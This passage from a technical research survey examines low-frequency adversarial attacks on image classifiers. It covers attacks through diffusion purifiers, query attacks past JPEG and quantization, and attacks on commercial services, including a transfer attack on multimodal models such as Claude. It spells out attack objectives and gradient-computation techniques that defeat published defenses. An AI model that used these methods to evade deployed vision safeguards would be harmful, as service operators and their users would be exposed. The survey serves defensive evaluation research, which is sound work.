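Adding more noise is not a practical remedy. Halving the smooth pattern would require a $\sigma$ of 1,250 levels, almost five times the full brightness range, which corresponds to a $t^*$ of about 0.67. DiffPure stops being useful well before that. In ImageNet results from *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (Pei, Ma and colleagues, 2025), raising $t^*$ from 0.3 to 0.4 lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 72.9% to 61.7% on clean images and from 48.2% to 41.7% under PGD.

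A real diffusion model is more capable than this linear denoiser. It can detect an edge from its surroundings and restore the fine detail there, and it may also detect shading that doesn't fit the scene. The calculation doesn't show whether the surviving perturbation still fools the classifier, whose input has changed in many other ways.

### Attacks computed without the purifier

Amerehi and Healy (2025) report the most favorable evidence for purification in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*. They attacked three ImageNet classifiers: the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the transformers ViT-B and Swin-B. The attack uses the Fourier transform to split an image into waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). It can rescale the magnitudes, shift the phases, change the pixels directly, or combine these changes. The table gives percent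 accuracy with DiffPure-style purification at $t^* = 0.15$, averaged over five versions of the attack.

| Classifier | Clean, no purifier | Attacked, no purifier | Clean, purified | Attacked, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 7.5 | 70.1 | 65.6 |
| ViT-B | 80.5 | 0.9 | 76.0 | 74.7 |
| Swin-B | 84.6 | 0.01 | 78.8 | 77.3 |

After purification, the attack lowered accuracy by only 4.5 percentage points on ResNet-50 and by less than 2 on the transformers. Purifying clean images lowered accuracy more than the attack did.

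However, Amerehi and Healy did not optimize the attack through the purifier. Its loss contains the bare classifier's prediction for the attacked image and a heavy penalty on distance from the original. They purified the images only after the attack had finished, so this is a grey-box test. The distance penalty also favors perturbations that only just cross the decision boundary, like the Carlini-Wagner perturbations that proved fragile under filtering on CIFAR-10.

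The attack's distortions were mainly high-frequency on ResNet-50 and middle- to low-frequency on the two transformers. If low-frequency perturbations survived purification and kept their effect, the transformers should have done worse than ResNet-50, but they did better. This is mild evidence against the simple frequency argument, though the perturbations may also have differed in size.

Amerehi and Healy also report that purification did better than adversarial training, with 66.2% accuracy compared with 39.5% for ResNet-50. The comparison is uneven if, as it appears, the attacker had the adversarially trained model's gradients but not the purifier's.

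*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a grey-box test that did include low-frequency attacks. An AI agent built on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B looked at a rendered shop page and chose one of five products. The attacker altered the photo of a wrong product by up to 64/255, which is clearly visible. For each page, the attacker tried five low-frequency perturbations and three designed to survive web processing such as JPEG compression, and the agent's accuracy on that page was its worst result across the eight.

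A fast, four-step version of the Divide-and-Conquer purifier kept the agent right on 87.5% of 60 pages. Simple transformations that lowered accuracy on clean pages as little kept it right on at most 40%. With purification at a fixed diffusion time, the share of pages the agent got right rose with the amount of noise, from 33.3% at a time of 0.048 to 75.0% at 0.175 and 85.0% at 0.2.

Lin and colleagues found that a median of 91% of the low-frequency perturbation's energy remained in the product photo after the four-step purifier. If the agent still chooses correctly when most of the perturbation survives, survival isn't enough for the attack to succeed. A perturbation computed on the model without the purifier may depend on details that purification disturbs, even when its broad shape survives. An attacker who optimizes through the purifier could avoid relying on those details.

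The same experiments exposed a weakness in purifiers that choose the noise level based on the image. One such purifier, SSNI, estimates how far an input departs from natural images and adds more noise to suspicious ones. Its estimator largely missed the low-frequency perturbation, much as the linear model would predict, and the estimated noise level rose by only about 1% on the perturbed product photos. Accuracy under this attack was 56.7% with SSNI and 75.0% with a fixed noise level that had the same accuracy on clean pages.

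### Getting the gradients right

Optimizing through a diffusion purifier is difficult, which for several years made purifiers look more robust than they were. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists three obstacles that made the standard AutoAttack fail: gradients that vanish or explode over the many denoising steps, the memory needed to compute them, and the randomness of the noise. *ADBM* (2024) found that earlier tests of DiffPure, even the adaptive ones, were insufficient. It used PGD with the full gradient, averaged over many noise samples.

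*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found further errors in the code that earlier studies used to compute exact gradients. For example, rounding could make the backward pass use slightly different diffusion times from the forward pass. Some purifiers guide each denoising step by comparing the image with the input, and earlier code left out the gradients through this guidance. The corrected code stores the image after every denoising step, then recomputes one step at a time during the backward pass. This gives exact gradients without holding the whole calculation in memory.

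On CIFAR-10, with a per-pixel budget of 8/255 and no restriction on frequency, the original evaluation of DiffPure reported 70.6% robust accuracy. The corrected gradients lowered this to 48.1%. An approximation from *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, which computes gradients through a shorter denoising process, had already reached 48.3%. In this test, a reasonable approximation of the gradient therefore gave the attack most of the improvement that the exact gradient did.

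Exact gradients mattered more for purifiers with guidance. MimicDiffusion builds its output from pure noise and uses the attacked image only as a guide, so an attacker who leaves out the guidance gradients gets almost no useful gradient. MimicDiffusion's published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.7%, but it fell to 25.8% under the corrected attack, even when the defender took a majority vote over 128 purified copies.

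The number of purified copies matters because each contains different noise. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, point out that testing a single copy underestimates the risk from an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly. In Kassis and colleagues' tests, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 35.2% with one copy. It fell to 17.2% when any error among ten copies counted as a successful attack, and rose to 39.5% when the defender used the majority label. With 128 copies, majority voting reached 47.7%.

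Kassis and colleagues also prove that an attack through the purifier works by changing the distribution of its outputs, which depends on a neural network that can itself be misled. This counters defenders' argument that the purifier's output must look like a natural image, whatever the input. The theorem doesn't specify how large a perturbation the attack needs, and it doesn't involve frequency. The 47.7% that DiffPure kept under a strong norm-bounded attack shows that the perturbation budget still matters.

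### The low-frequency attack in DiffBreak

To defeat the majority vote, Kassis and colleagues adapted a method for removing watermarks from images. Their attack passes the image through a chain of smoothing filters, each of which replaces a pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors. An ordinary filter uses the same weights everywhere. Here every pixel has its own weights, and the attack learns them, together with a direct change $\delta$ to the image, by solving

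$$\min_{\theta,\,\delta}\; \ell\big(F_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big) + c\,\max\!\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(x, F_\theta(x+\delta)) - 0.05,\; 0\big).$$

$F_\theta$ is the chain of filters with weights $\theta$. The filters give less weight to neighboring pixels with very different colors, which protects edges. The loss $\ell$ falls as the purified copies move away from the correct label $y$. LPIPS measures perceptual distance by comparing how a neural network responds to two images. The second term penalizes the attack only when this distance exceeds 0.05, a level at which earlier work had found differences hard for people to notice.

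The attack averaged its gradients over up to 128 noise samples and counted as successful only if it changed the majority label. The table shows robust accuracy, in percent, under this attack and AutoAttack, with per-pixel budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Both attacks used the corrected gradients on 256 images, and the defender took a majority vote over 128 copies on CIFAR-10 and 8 on ImageNet. GDMP is a guided purifier.

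| Dataset and classifier | Purifier | AutoAttack | Low-frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | DiffPure | 47.7 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | GDMP | 32.8 | 0.4 |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | DiffPure | 29.7 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | DiffPure | 32.8 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | GDMP | 32.8 | 0.4 |

The low-frequency attack also defeated the other purifier and classifier pairs tested, leaving at most 2.7% accuracy. Adversarial training didn't help, as accuracy fell to 0.8% with an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier behind DiffPure. These results are strong evidence that the purifiers don't stop an attacker who knows how they work and may make any change within the perceptual limit, but weaker evidence about low frequencies.

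### How much the frequency restriction contributes

The exact gradients can't explain the gap in the table, because both attacks used them. But the low-frequency attack also changed the distance measure, the optimizer and the loss. An LPIPS distance of 0.05 doesn't cap the change to any pixel, so the attack could move some pixels by much more than 8/255. Kassis and colleagues say they used smooth changes because these allow larger perturbations without visible damage and because they resist the purifier's noise. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

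Results from a second attack in the same paper, StAdv, suggest that the looser distance measure accounts for much of the effect. StAdv fools a classifier by shifting pixels slightly. It has no norm budget and no low-frequency restriction, and moving an edge changes both the high and low frequencies of an image. StAdv also defeated every purifier under the majority vote. The distortions weren't noticeable on CIFAR-10, according to Kassis and colleagues, but they ruined the images on ImageNet. An attack therefore doesn't need low-frequency changes to beat these purifiers on small images, but the smoothing filters appear to make a successful attack much less visible on large ones.

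It is also unclear how low-frequency the attack is. It has no cutoff in the DCT or Fourier spectrum, and its CIFAR-10 filters span only 3 to 7 pixels. The filters smooth the photograph as well as the added change $\delta$, and removing fine detail from the photograph is a high-frequency perturbation. The learned weights and the protection of edges may keep this high-frequency part small, but only a spectrum of the finished perturbations could show that. Sharma and colleagues' frequency masks give a much firmer guarantee that a perturbation is low-frequency.

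Lin and colleagues held the distance measure fixed in their adaptive test. The attacker started from the best grey-box perturbation and took 60 gradient steps through the purifier, once with all frequencies available and once with only low ones. Counting the worst outcome for each page, they found that the four-step purifier's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 57.5%. Knowledge of the defense helped the attacker, but the combined figure doesn't show which of the two attacks was responsible.

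Extra noise recovered much of the lost accuracy. When Lin and colleagues raised the diffusion time from 0.2 to 0.3 over most of the page, accuracy under the adaptive attack rose to 80.8%, while accuracy on clean pages fell by only about two more points. Under the linear model, extra noise should help little against a very smooth pattern. Either the successful perturbations weren't that smooth, or stronger noise made them harder to find. The accuracies under attack are upper limits, since a better attack might lower them.

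Two more tests would isolate the effect of frequency. One would run the exact-gradient attack at 8/255 with a low-frequency mask and with control masks of the same size. The other would run the LPIPS attack with the same optimizer but without its filters. Until someone runs these tests, the DiffBreak results show that low-frequency changes are an effective way to defeat a purifier, but not that they are more effective than other changes of equal size or visibility.

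### Purifiers that keep the low frequencies

Pei and colleagues' purifier, FreqPure, relies on the assumption that attacks barely change low frequencies. They compared the Fourier transforms of clean and attacked ImageNet images and found that the damage to both amplitude and phase grew with frequency. Ordinary purification adds noise at every frequency, so they argue that it needlessly damages low-frequency content that the attack barely changed.

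FreqPure therefore copies some of that content back. At each denoising step, the diffusion model estimates the clean image. FreqPure replaces the lowest-frequency amplitudes of this estimate with those of the attacked image, and keeps the lowest-frequency phases within a small range of the attacked image's phases. With the best CIFAR-10 settings, it copies the amplitudes of all frequencies less than 3 from the center of the spectrum, which is 25 of the 1,024 coefficients in each channel.

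On CIFAR-10, these two operations raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 71.7% to 77.4% and slightly improved accuracy on clean images. Copying the amplitudes alone gave the same robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy by almost three points. Pei and colleagues approximated the gradients with a shortened denoising process, and they acknowledge that computing them accurately is still a problem. PGD with twice as many steps lowered accuracy to 59.4%.

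The assumption behind the design is weaker than the frequency plots suggest. Pei and colleagues measured amplitude damage as a percentage of the clean image's amplitude, which exaggerates changes at high frequencies, just as the log-ratio spectra of attacked CIFAR-10 images do. The phase measurement has a similar bias, because a given perturbation shifts the phase of a weak wave more than that of a strong one. The attacks they measured also had no frequency restriction, so the plots don't rule out attacks that put their perturbations at other frequencies.

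An attacker who knows FreqPure's design can get around the noise by changing the copied amplitudes. FreqPure restores these changes at full strength at every denoising step, however large $t^*$ is. In the linear model, an ordinary purifier already leaves such changes almost intact, so the copying may make little practical difference on large images. More importantly, the defender can no longer suppress the changes by adding noise.

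The copied region is small, which limits the attacker. When Sharma and colleagues restricted their attack on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to a similarly narrow range, it added only about a third as much error as the full attack. The restricted attack could also change phases freely, while FreqPure constrains some of them. Pei and colleagues did not test a low-frequency attack, so FreqPure's accuracy under one is unknown.

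### TARO's reported resistance

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, are the first among these authors to test a new purifier against the DiffBreak attack. Standard purification adds noise once and then removes it. TARO instead starts from the attacked image and adjusts it over about 20 rounds. In each round, the diffusion model denoises two copies of the current image, one with little noise and one with more. The first result, $u_f$, keeps fine detail but may also keep some of the perturbation. The second, $u_c$, is smoother and less affected by the attack. The purifier then moves the image toward

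$$u_c + \gamma\,(u_f - u_c),$$

where $\gamma$ controls how much detail returns. The version they tested against DiffBreak is a hybrid, TARO-2-AA, which also contains a second network trained to recognize the perturbations that attacks produce. That network comes from their earlier purifier, AAOpt.

Two standard purifiers fell to 0.0% accuracy under the DiffBreak attack on CIFAR-10, while AAOpt kept 85.4% and the hybrid kept 90.1%. Wesego and Rooshenas used 64 images in each of three trials because the attack requires a lot of computation. AAOpt's accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.4 points across trials, so the hybrid's lead is not convincing. AAOpt alone showed most of the hybrid's resistance, which suggests that the resistance comes from features the two purifiers share, such as the repeated adjustment or the network trained on attacks, and not from TARO's use of two noise levels.

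They ran the attack directly on the hybrid, with 100 steps and gradients averaged over 20 noise samples. In that sense it was adapted to TARO. But they don't give the LPIPS limit or state whether they computed gradients through all the rounds of adjustment or used the one-step approximation from their main PGD tests.

The missing detail about gradients matters because the paper itself shows that such tests can badly overstate robustness. Each round of adjustment follows a gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate through that gradient, which requires second derivatives that common software discards by default. Wesego and Rooshenas reexamined CLIPure, another purifier that works by repeated adjustment, and found that its reported robust accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0% both fell to 0.0% once the attack kept the second derivatives.

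When Wesego and Rooshenas computed the low-frequency perturbations on a standard purifier and transferred them to the hybrid, the hybrid kept 94.7% accuracy. Attacking it directly lowered accuracy by only another 4.6 points, about three images out of 64. The small difference could mean that the hybrid is very robust, but it could also mean that the direct attack's gradients were uninformative.

Other tests favor the hybrid. Under AutoAttack with gradients through the full adjustment process, it kept 87.5% accuracy on 128 images, about the same as under the approximate PGD attack. TARO without the second network fell from 88.3% to 71.1% in the full test. Removing a step that could have blocked gradients made little difference to either version under PGD. These tests all used a per-pixel budget of 8/255, so they support the hybrid's robustness in general but don't confirm the low-frequency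 result.

There is no DiffBreak result for TARO without the second network, but its other results suggest it might do poorly. Its accuracy was 88.3% under per-pixel PGD but 69.2% under a Euclidean budget. Wesego and Rooshenas attribute the difference to smoother, more widely spread distortions, which low-frequency attacks also produce. Settling whether the hybrid resists such distortions would require repeating the DiffBreak attack at an LPIPS limit of 0.05, with gradients through every round and the second network included.

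## Query attacks on classifiers that compress or quantize their input

Attacks on diffusion purifiers can backpropagate gradients through the purifier, but an attacker who can only query a classifier has no gradients to use. Guo and colleagues tested whether low-frequency noise can make up for the missing gradients when the preprocessor applies JPEG compression or reduces the number of brightness levels.

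### The two attacks and the change to each

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* introduced the boundary attack, which moves a misclassified image $z$ toward the photograph $x$. Each step adds scaled random noise $\eta$ to $z$ and projects the result onto the sphere around $x$ that passes through $z$. The attack then moves this candidate slightly toward $x$ and keeps it only if the label is still wrong.

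The natural evolution strategies (NES) attack estimates the gradient from noise images $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_m$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, weighting each one by the loss $\ell$ that it produces:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{m\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell(z+\eta_i)\,\eta_i.$$

The attack then moves $z$ to reduce the loss for its target label and clips each pixel's change to 0.03 of the brightness range, or about 8/255.

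Guo and colleagues restrict each attack by drawing random numbers for only the lowest DCT coefficients, setting the rest to zero and transforming back. They change nothing else in the NES attack. In the boundary attack, they also fix the noise step at a large size, whereas the unrestricted version adjusts it according to how often recent candidates succeeded.

The cut-off is the fraction of each side of the coefficient grid that the attack may use. For NES it hardly mattered, and they used one half throughout. The boundary attack chooses it separately for each image with Hyperband, a method for comparing settings by elimination. Several runs start with cut-offs of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, and after every 500 steps the attack drops the less successful half, until one cut-off remains. No fixed value did as well. Wide subspaces made rapid progress for about 2,500 steps and then stalled, while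 narrow ones progressed more slowly but reached smaller perturbations. (The linear model suggests the reverse, that a narrow subspace is quick to search but soon runs out of useful directions.)

### Savings on an undefended network

The baseline is a ResNet-50 with standard ImageNet training. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) attacked the same architecture with SimBA, a score-based attack that adds or subtracts one pattern at a time and keeps the change if the probability of the correct class falls. Each pattern is a single color value of one pixel in the unrestricted version and a low-frequency cosine in the other.

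| Attack | Median queries, unrestricted | Median queries, low-frequency | Query advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary, untargeted | 4,020 | 1,128 | 3.6 |
| NES, targeted | 22,389 | 12,444 | 1.8 |
| SimBA, untargeted | 944 | 582 | 1.6 |
| SimBA, targeted | 7,038 | 4,854 | 1.4 |

The boundary attack's larger advantage comes partly from a difference in procedure. The unrestricted version uses two queries per step, one after adding the noise and one after moving toward the photograph. The low-frequency version needs only one because its noise step is fixed. Counted in steps, the medians are about 2,010 and 1,128, a ratio of 1.8, the same as for NES. The saved query counts as a benefit of low frequencies only if a large fixed step would fail in the full space, which Guo and colleagues don't report testing.

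It is also unclear how many queries are needed to choose the cut-off. Even with one run per cut-off, four runs would use 2,000 queries before the first elimination, more than the median of 1,128. Either the attack succeeded on half the images before dropping any cut-off, or the median includes only queries from the surviving run, in which case the true total is higher.

However, the advantage grew when the attack had to make a smaller perturbation. To reach an average Euclidean length of 6.98, instead of the usual limit of 12.27, the boundary attack needed 14,217 queries without the restriction and 2,926 with it. The NES medians slightly understate the advantage because they leave out failures, and the unrestricted attack failed more often (5.3% of images versus 1.4%).

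*Guessing Smart* found a similar reduction in queries with Perlin noise, a smooth random texture from computer graphics. In targeted attacks on an undefended Inception network, the boundary attack succeeded on 31% of images after 5,000 queries with Perlin noise, compared with 33% after 15,000 queries with ordinary noise.

Guo and colleagues didn't run the frequency controls that Sharma and colleagues used for gradient attacks. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) came closer to such a control in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*. They split CIFAR-10 images into eight frequency bands and ran a SimBA-like attack on a ResNet-50 within some of them. The attack succeeded 95.5% of the time in the lowest band, with a median of 153 queries, compared with 63.7% and 251 queries in one higher band and 82.2% and 192 queries in another. This suggests that low-frequency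 attacks need fewer queries partly because of the frequencies themselves, and not only because the search space is smaller. Searching all three bands together raised success to 99.5%, with a median of 180 queries.

The saving didn't appear on CIFAR-10, where both versions of SimBA needed about 300 queries, as expected from the theory for small images. *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers* (Zhou, Shi and Wang, 2024) restricted a label-only attack to the lowest 3 by 3 frequency coefficients of each 16-pixel patch and concentrated it on patches with more detail. The success rate rose from 24% to 67% on a small vision transformer but fell from 67% to 50% on a ResNet-50.

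The same experiments are a reason for caution about all such comparisons, because implementation details can evidently matter as much as the choice of frequencies. When Zhou and colleagues moved the original attack from pixels to DCT coefficients without removing any frequencies, its success rate on the ResNet-50 fell from 67% to 26%. Gaussian noise has the same distribution in either representation, so that change alone should make no difference.

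### The test against JPEG and 3-bit images

Guo and colleagues preprocessed the input to a ResNet-50 with either JPEG compression at quality 75 or a reduction to 3 bits per color value. They attacked 1,000 images that the network classified correctly after preprocessing, and plotted the average mean squared error against the number of queries. The unrestricted boundary attack made no progress against either preprocessor. The low-frequency attack reduced the average error to about 0.001 after 30,000 queries, without information about which preprocessor was used.

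Under this attack, then, the restriction determined whether the search worked at all, a much larger effect than a fourfold reduction in queries. The preprocessors still made the attack need many more queries. On the undefended network, half the images reached an error of 0.001 within 1,128 queries, while behind a preprocessor the average took about 30,000 to reach that error. An average can also obscure failures on individual images, and the paper shows one on which both versions failed.

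The evidence has other limits. Both transformations are fixed and fairly mild, the network behind them had no adversarial training, and Guo and colleagues tested only the boundary attack against them, not NES. They also changed two things at once by giving the low-frequency attack a large fixed step as well as smooth noise. When a preprocessor erases small changes, the size of the step could matter as much as its frequency. Without a middle- or high-frequency control, the test can't show how low the frequencies have to be.

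### Why rounding affects pixel noise more

Reducing a color value to 3 bits leaves eight possible values, about 36 units apart on a scale from 0 to 255. A pixel keeps its rounded value unless the perturbation pushes it past a threshold, which changes the rounded value by 36 units. A mean squared error of 0.001 corresponds to a change of about 8 units per pixel. In a textured area, where pixels lie at random distances from the nearest threshold, a change of this size moves roughly 8 in 36 pixels to a new rounded value.

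With pixel noise, some of those pixels jump up and others down, so the jumps mostly cancel over a small area. With a smooth brightening, they all jump up, and the average brightness of the area still rises by about 8 units.

A rough calculation shows how much of each perturbation remains visible in the DCT. The jumps average 8 units but vary around that value with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{8 \times 36 - 8^2} \approx 15 \text{ units}.$$

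This rounding error spreads evenly over all the coefficients. Pixel noise does too, so each coefficient contains 8 units of perturbation and 15 of error. A smooth perturbation of the same length is concentrated in one coefficient out of every 64, so each of those contains $8 \times \sqrt{64} = 64$ units of perturbation and still only 15 of error.

Rounding interferes more with the boundary attack, because each query tests a step much smaller than the whole perturbation. A step of 1.6 units per pixel changes each coefficient by 1.6 units for pixel noise and about 13 for smooth noise, compared with a rounding error of about 7. The result of each query in the unrestricted attack then mostly reflects rounding. This calculation depends on texture, because in a flat area far from any threshold, rounding removes a small smooth change as completely as it removes noise.

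JPEG compression preserves smooth changes better than pixel noise. At quality 75, with the standard brightness table, JPEG rounds the coefficient for a block's average in steps of 8 and the coefficient for its finest pattern in steps of 50. Brightening an entire block by 8 units changes the average's coefficient by 64, or eight steps. Pixel noise of 8 units changes each coefficient by only about 8. Most fine-pattern coefficients in a photograph are close to zero, so JPEG still rounds them to zero after this noise is added.

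However, a perturbation needn't be very smooth to survive. *Checkerboard* (2026) studied backdoor triggers, patterns an attacker plants in training data so that the model later reacts to them. On CIFAR-10, JPEG at quality 75 cut the success rate of a checkerboard with one-pixel squares to below 1%. A coarser checkerboard of the same strength, 20/255, succeeded 94.6% of the time. If its squares are two pixels wide, the pattern repeats every four pixels, while the finest pattern in the one-eighth subspace of a 224-pixel photograph repeats every 16. A query attack confined to middle frequencies might therefore have survived JPEG too.

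### Attacks that take the preprocessor into account

Stronger unrestricted attacks succeed against these defenses, so the unrestricted attack's failure is not good evidence for them. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes how Shin and Song bypassed JPEG entirely by building a differentiable version of it, which lets an ordinary gradient attack optimize through the compression. In *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025), attacks of this kind reduced the accuracy of a JPEG-defended ResNet-50 from 100% to between 17% and 28% on Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet.

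Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, showed that attackers who see only the classifier's labels can also adapt to preprocessing, without the gradients those earlier attackers had. A preprocessor maps many inputs to the same image, so an attack that ignores it wastes queries on changes that never reach the classifier. Their attack runs each probe through a copy of the preprocessor and uses the change that remains as the direction of the probe. It then backpropagates the estimated gradient through a differentiable version of the preprocessor. The attacker has to know the preprocessor, but identifying a JPEG quality setting took only about 70 queries.

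The table gives the average Euclidean length of the perturbations that two targeted attacks found on an ImageNet ResNet-18, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. HopSkipJumpAttack searches the full space of perturbations, while QEBA searches a smaller one, normally of smooth patterns.

| Preprocessor | HopSkipJump, unaware | HopSkipJump, aware | QEBA, unaware | QEBA, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
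| None | 32.2 | – | 19.1 | – |
| 4-bit values | 63.7 | 39.3 | 56.4 | 28.8 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 63.2 | 25.1 | 52.7 | 21.0 |
| Learned compression | 92.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 | 75.8 |

Against JPEG compression, knowing the preprocessor helped far more than searching a smaller space. The preprocessor-aware version of HopSkipJumpAttack searched all frequencies and found perturbations less than half as large as those from QEBA, which searched a smaller space but did not account for JPEG.

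These results also conflict with the idea that such preprocessors do not distort smooth probes. QEBA's perturbations were 41% shorter than HopSkipJumpAttack's without a preprocessor, but only 11% shorter with 4-bit quantization and 17% shorter with JPEG. These results may differ from Guo and colleagues' because QEBA estimates gradients from short probes, which rounding can distort even when they are smooth, while the low-frequency boundary attack takes large steps. However, Sitawarin and colleagues tuned every attack's settings, so a poorly chosen probe length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

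Their untargeted results suggest that the stalling was mostly a weakness of the boundary attack, and that an unrestricted query attack can make progress against such preprocessors without adapting to them. HopSkipJumpAttack, with no adaptation or frequency restriction, reached average lengths of 9.2 behind JPEG and 9.7 behind 4-bit quantization, both within the limit of 12.27 that Guo and colleagues used to define success. The networks differ, and the quantization was milder than in Guo and colleagues' tests (4 bits rather than 3), but the JPEG compression was stronger (quality 60 rather than 75).

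### Trained denoisers, random noise and newer attacks

Learned preprocessors were harder to attack. Sitawarin and colleagues placed SwinIR, a transformer trained to remove noise, in front of the same ResNet-18. The average perturbation length for untargeted HopSkipJumpAttack rose from 3.6 to 24.4, and the preprocessor-aware version reduced it only to 10.5. Networks trained to compress images gave similar results. In the targeted test on learned compression, the smaller search space gave no advantage when both attacks accounted for the preprocessor.

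Random noise obstructs label-only attacks differently. The same image can receive different labels on successive queries, so an attacker can't locate the decision boundary precisely. In *Closing the Gap*, Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues (2023) report that on CIFAR-10, noise with a standard deviation of 0.07 of the brightness range raised robust accuracy by almost 13% under PopSkipJump, an attack designed for randomized classifiers, but lowered clean accuracy by almost 30%. They therefore add noise only when the classifier's confidence is low, as it must be near a decision boundary. This improved robust accuracy by up to 9% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on CIFAR-100, and reduced clean accuracy by at most 2%. The experiments compare defenses, not frequency ranges, so they don't show whether smooth probes would work better against the noise.

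More recent work mostly applies the defense after the attack has finished. In *Latent Danger Zone* (2025), adversarial images computed on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 still succeeded 65.4% of the time after JPEG compression and 88.3% after diffusion purification. *VisualJevBench* (2026) found that JPEG, median filtering, resizing and color quantization stopped only 18% to 28% of successful query attacks on vision models that return decisions such as scores and boxes. Median filtering stopped the most, but it also made 13.9% of the correct box decisions wrong. Neither result depends on restricting the attack to low frequencies, so both are further evidence that simple preprocessing is a weak defense in general.

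*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) steered its perturbations toward low frequencies in a transfer attack on commercial models that take images and text. Under JPEG compression at quality 75, the attack's success rate on Claude was 9.3 percentage points higher than that of an earlier attack, M-Attack-V2. The lead was larger, at 16 points, when the defender cropped the image and enlarged it again. Cropping isn't a frequency filter, so resistance to compression can't be the only reason the attack did better.

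### Google Cloud Vision

Attackers don't know the model or preprocessing behind Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labeling service. Guo and colleagues describe an attack on one photograph, whose top label was "dog breed". The low-frequency boundary attack changed the top label to "close-up", and the perturbation was fairly unobtrusive after 1,000 queries. The unrestricted attack hadn't found a small enough perturbation after 8,000 queries.

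*Guessing Smart* attacks two more images, using a boundary attack with smooth noise. The service labeled a person as a bear after 346 queries, although the perturbation was still visible, and its output for a street scene no longer mentioned pedestrians after 1,000 queries. Without an unrestricted attack for comparison, these examples show that the attack can work, but not that low frequencies reduced the number of queries.

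Guo, Gardner and colleagues ran the only test on more than a few images. They attacked 50 photographs and counted an attack as successful if it removed the service's top three labels. After 5,000 queries, the low-frequency boundary attack had succeeded on 25% of them and SimBA on about 70%. SimBA had an advantage because it used the service's confidence scores, while the boundary attack used only labels. This test didn't include an unrestricted boundary attack either, so the only direct comparison between low-frequency and unrestricted queries on this service is the one photograph of a dog.

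Even a reliable advantage on such a service wouldn't show that low-frequency attacks get past a defense, because most services resize the images they receive. Resizing can favor these attacks even when it isn't intended as a defense, since interpolation averages neighboring pixels, which removes fine noise and keeps smooth patterns. When Sitawarin and colleagues shrank 1,024-pixel images to 224 pixels by bilinear interpolation, QEBA's perturbations were 52% shorter than HopSkipJumpAttack's, compared with 41% shorter without resizing.

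## Query attacks on adversarially trained models

The linear model predicts that restricting an attack to low frequencies reduces the number of queries more against an adversarially trained network than against a standard one, because adversarial training moves the gradient into the frequencies that the attack searches. To test this, an experimenter could run the same attack with and without the restriction on a standard network and on an adversarially trained network of the same architecture, then compare the queries needed. The prediction holds only if the restriction reduces queries on the adversarially trained network, and does so by a larger factor than on the standard network.

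All four runs need the same perturbation budget and query cap, and the results have to include failed attacks. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) reports that AutoAttack, which can use gradients, changed the label of only 43.8% of images on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at 4/255. The median number of queries over all images is undefined when more than half of them have no known successful attack, and a median over the successes covers only the easiest images. Plotting the success rate against the number of queries avoids both problems.

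The low-frequency attack may succeed more often with few queries, and the unrestricted attack with many. Suppose an attacker who knew the gradient could fool the network on a given image with a share $\beta$ of the perturbation budget. On a 224-pixel image, a gradient estimate from 1,000 random probes in the full space suffices only if $\beta$ is below about 0.08. In the 28 by 28 subspace, with $\rho = 0.75$, the limit rises to 0.56. With unlimited queries, however, the unrestricted attack can succeed at any $\beta$ up to 1, while the low-frequency attack is limited to 0.87. Sharma and colleagues found such a ceiling in their white-box attack on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where success fell as the restriction tightened. A study that stops at 1,000 queries could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one that continues to 100,000.

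None of the studies below includes all four runs. The SimBA experiments by Guo and colleagues cover the two runs on standardly trained models, for three ImageNet architectures (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception v3). Evidence about adversarially trained networks comes from studies that had other aims.

### Smooth noise in the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge

An appendix to *Guessing Smart* describes the team's entries to the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge. The organizers ran each attack against the five best defended models at the time. Each attack received only the model's top label and could make up to 1,000 queries per image. Its score was the median Euclidean length of its perturbations over 200 Tiny ImageNet images, each 64 pixels wide, so lower was better.

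The team first tried random guessing. Their program added a random pattern of fixed length to the photograph, checked the label, and used binary search to shorten the pattern whenever the label changed. The median length was 11.15 with independent noise in every pixel and 4.28 with Perlin noise, the smooth random texture that the team also used on undefended networks. The team meant this as a dummy entry, but it reached the top ten of the untargeted track.

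Random guessing also gives a rough measurement of the predicted query advantage. In the linear model, a random pattern of length 1 typically changes the loss by $\|g\|/\sqrt{d}$ in the full space and by $\|g\|\sqrt{\rho/k}$ in a low-frequency subspace. For the same number of guesses, the required lengths therefore differ by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\rho\,\frac{d}{k}},$$

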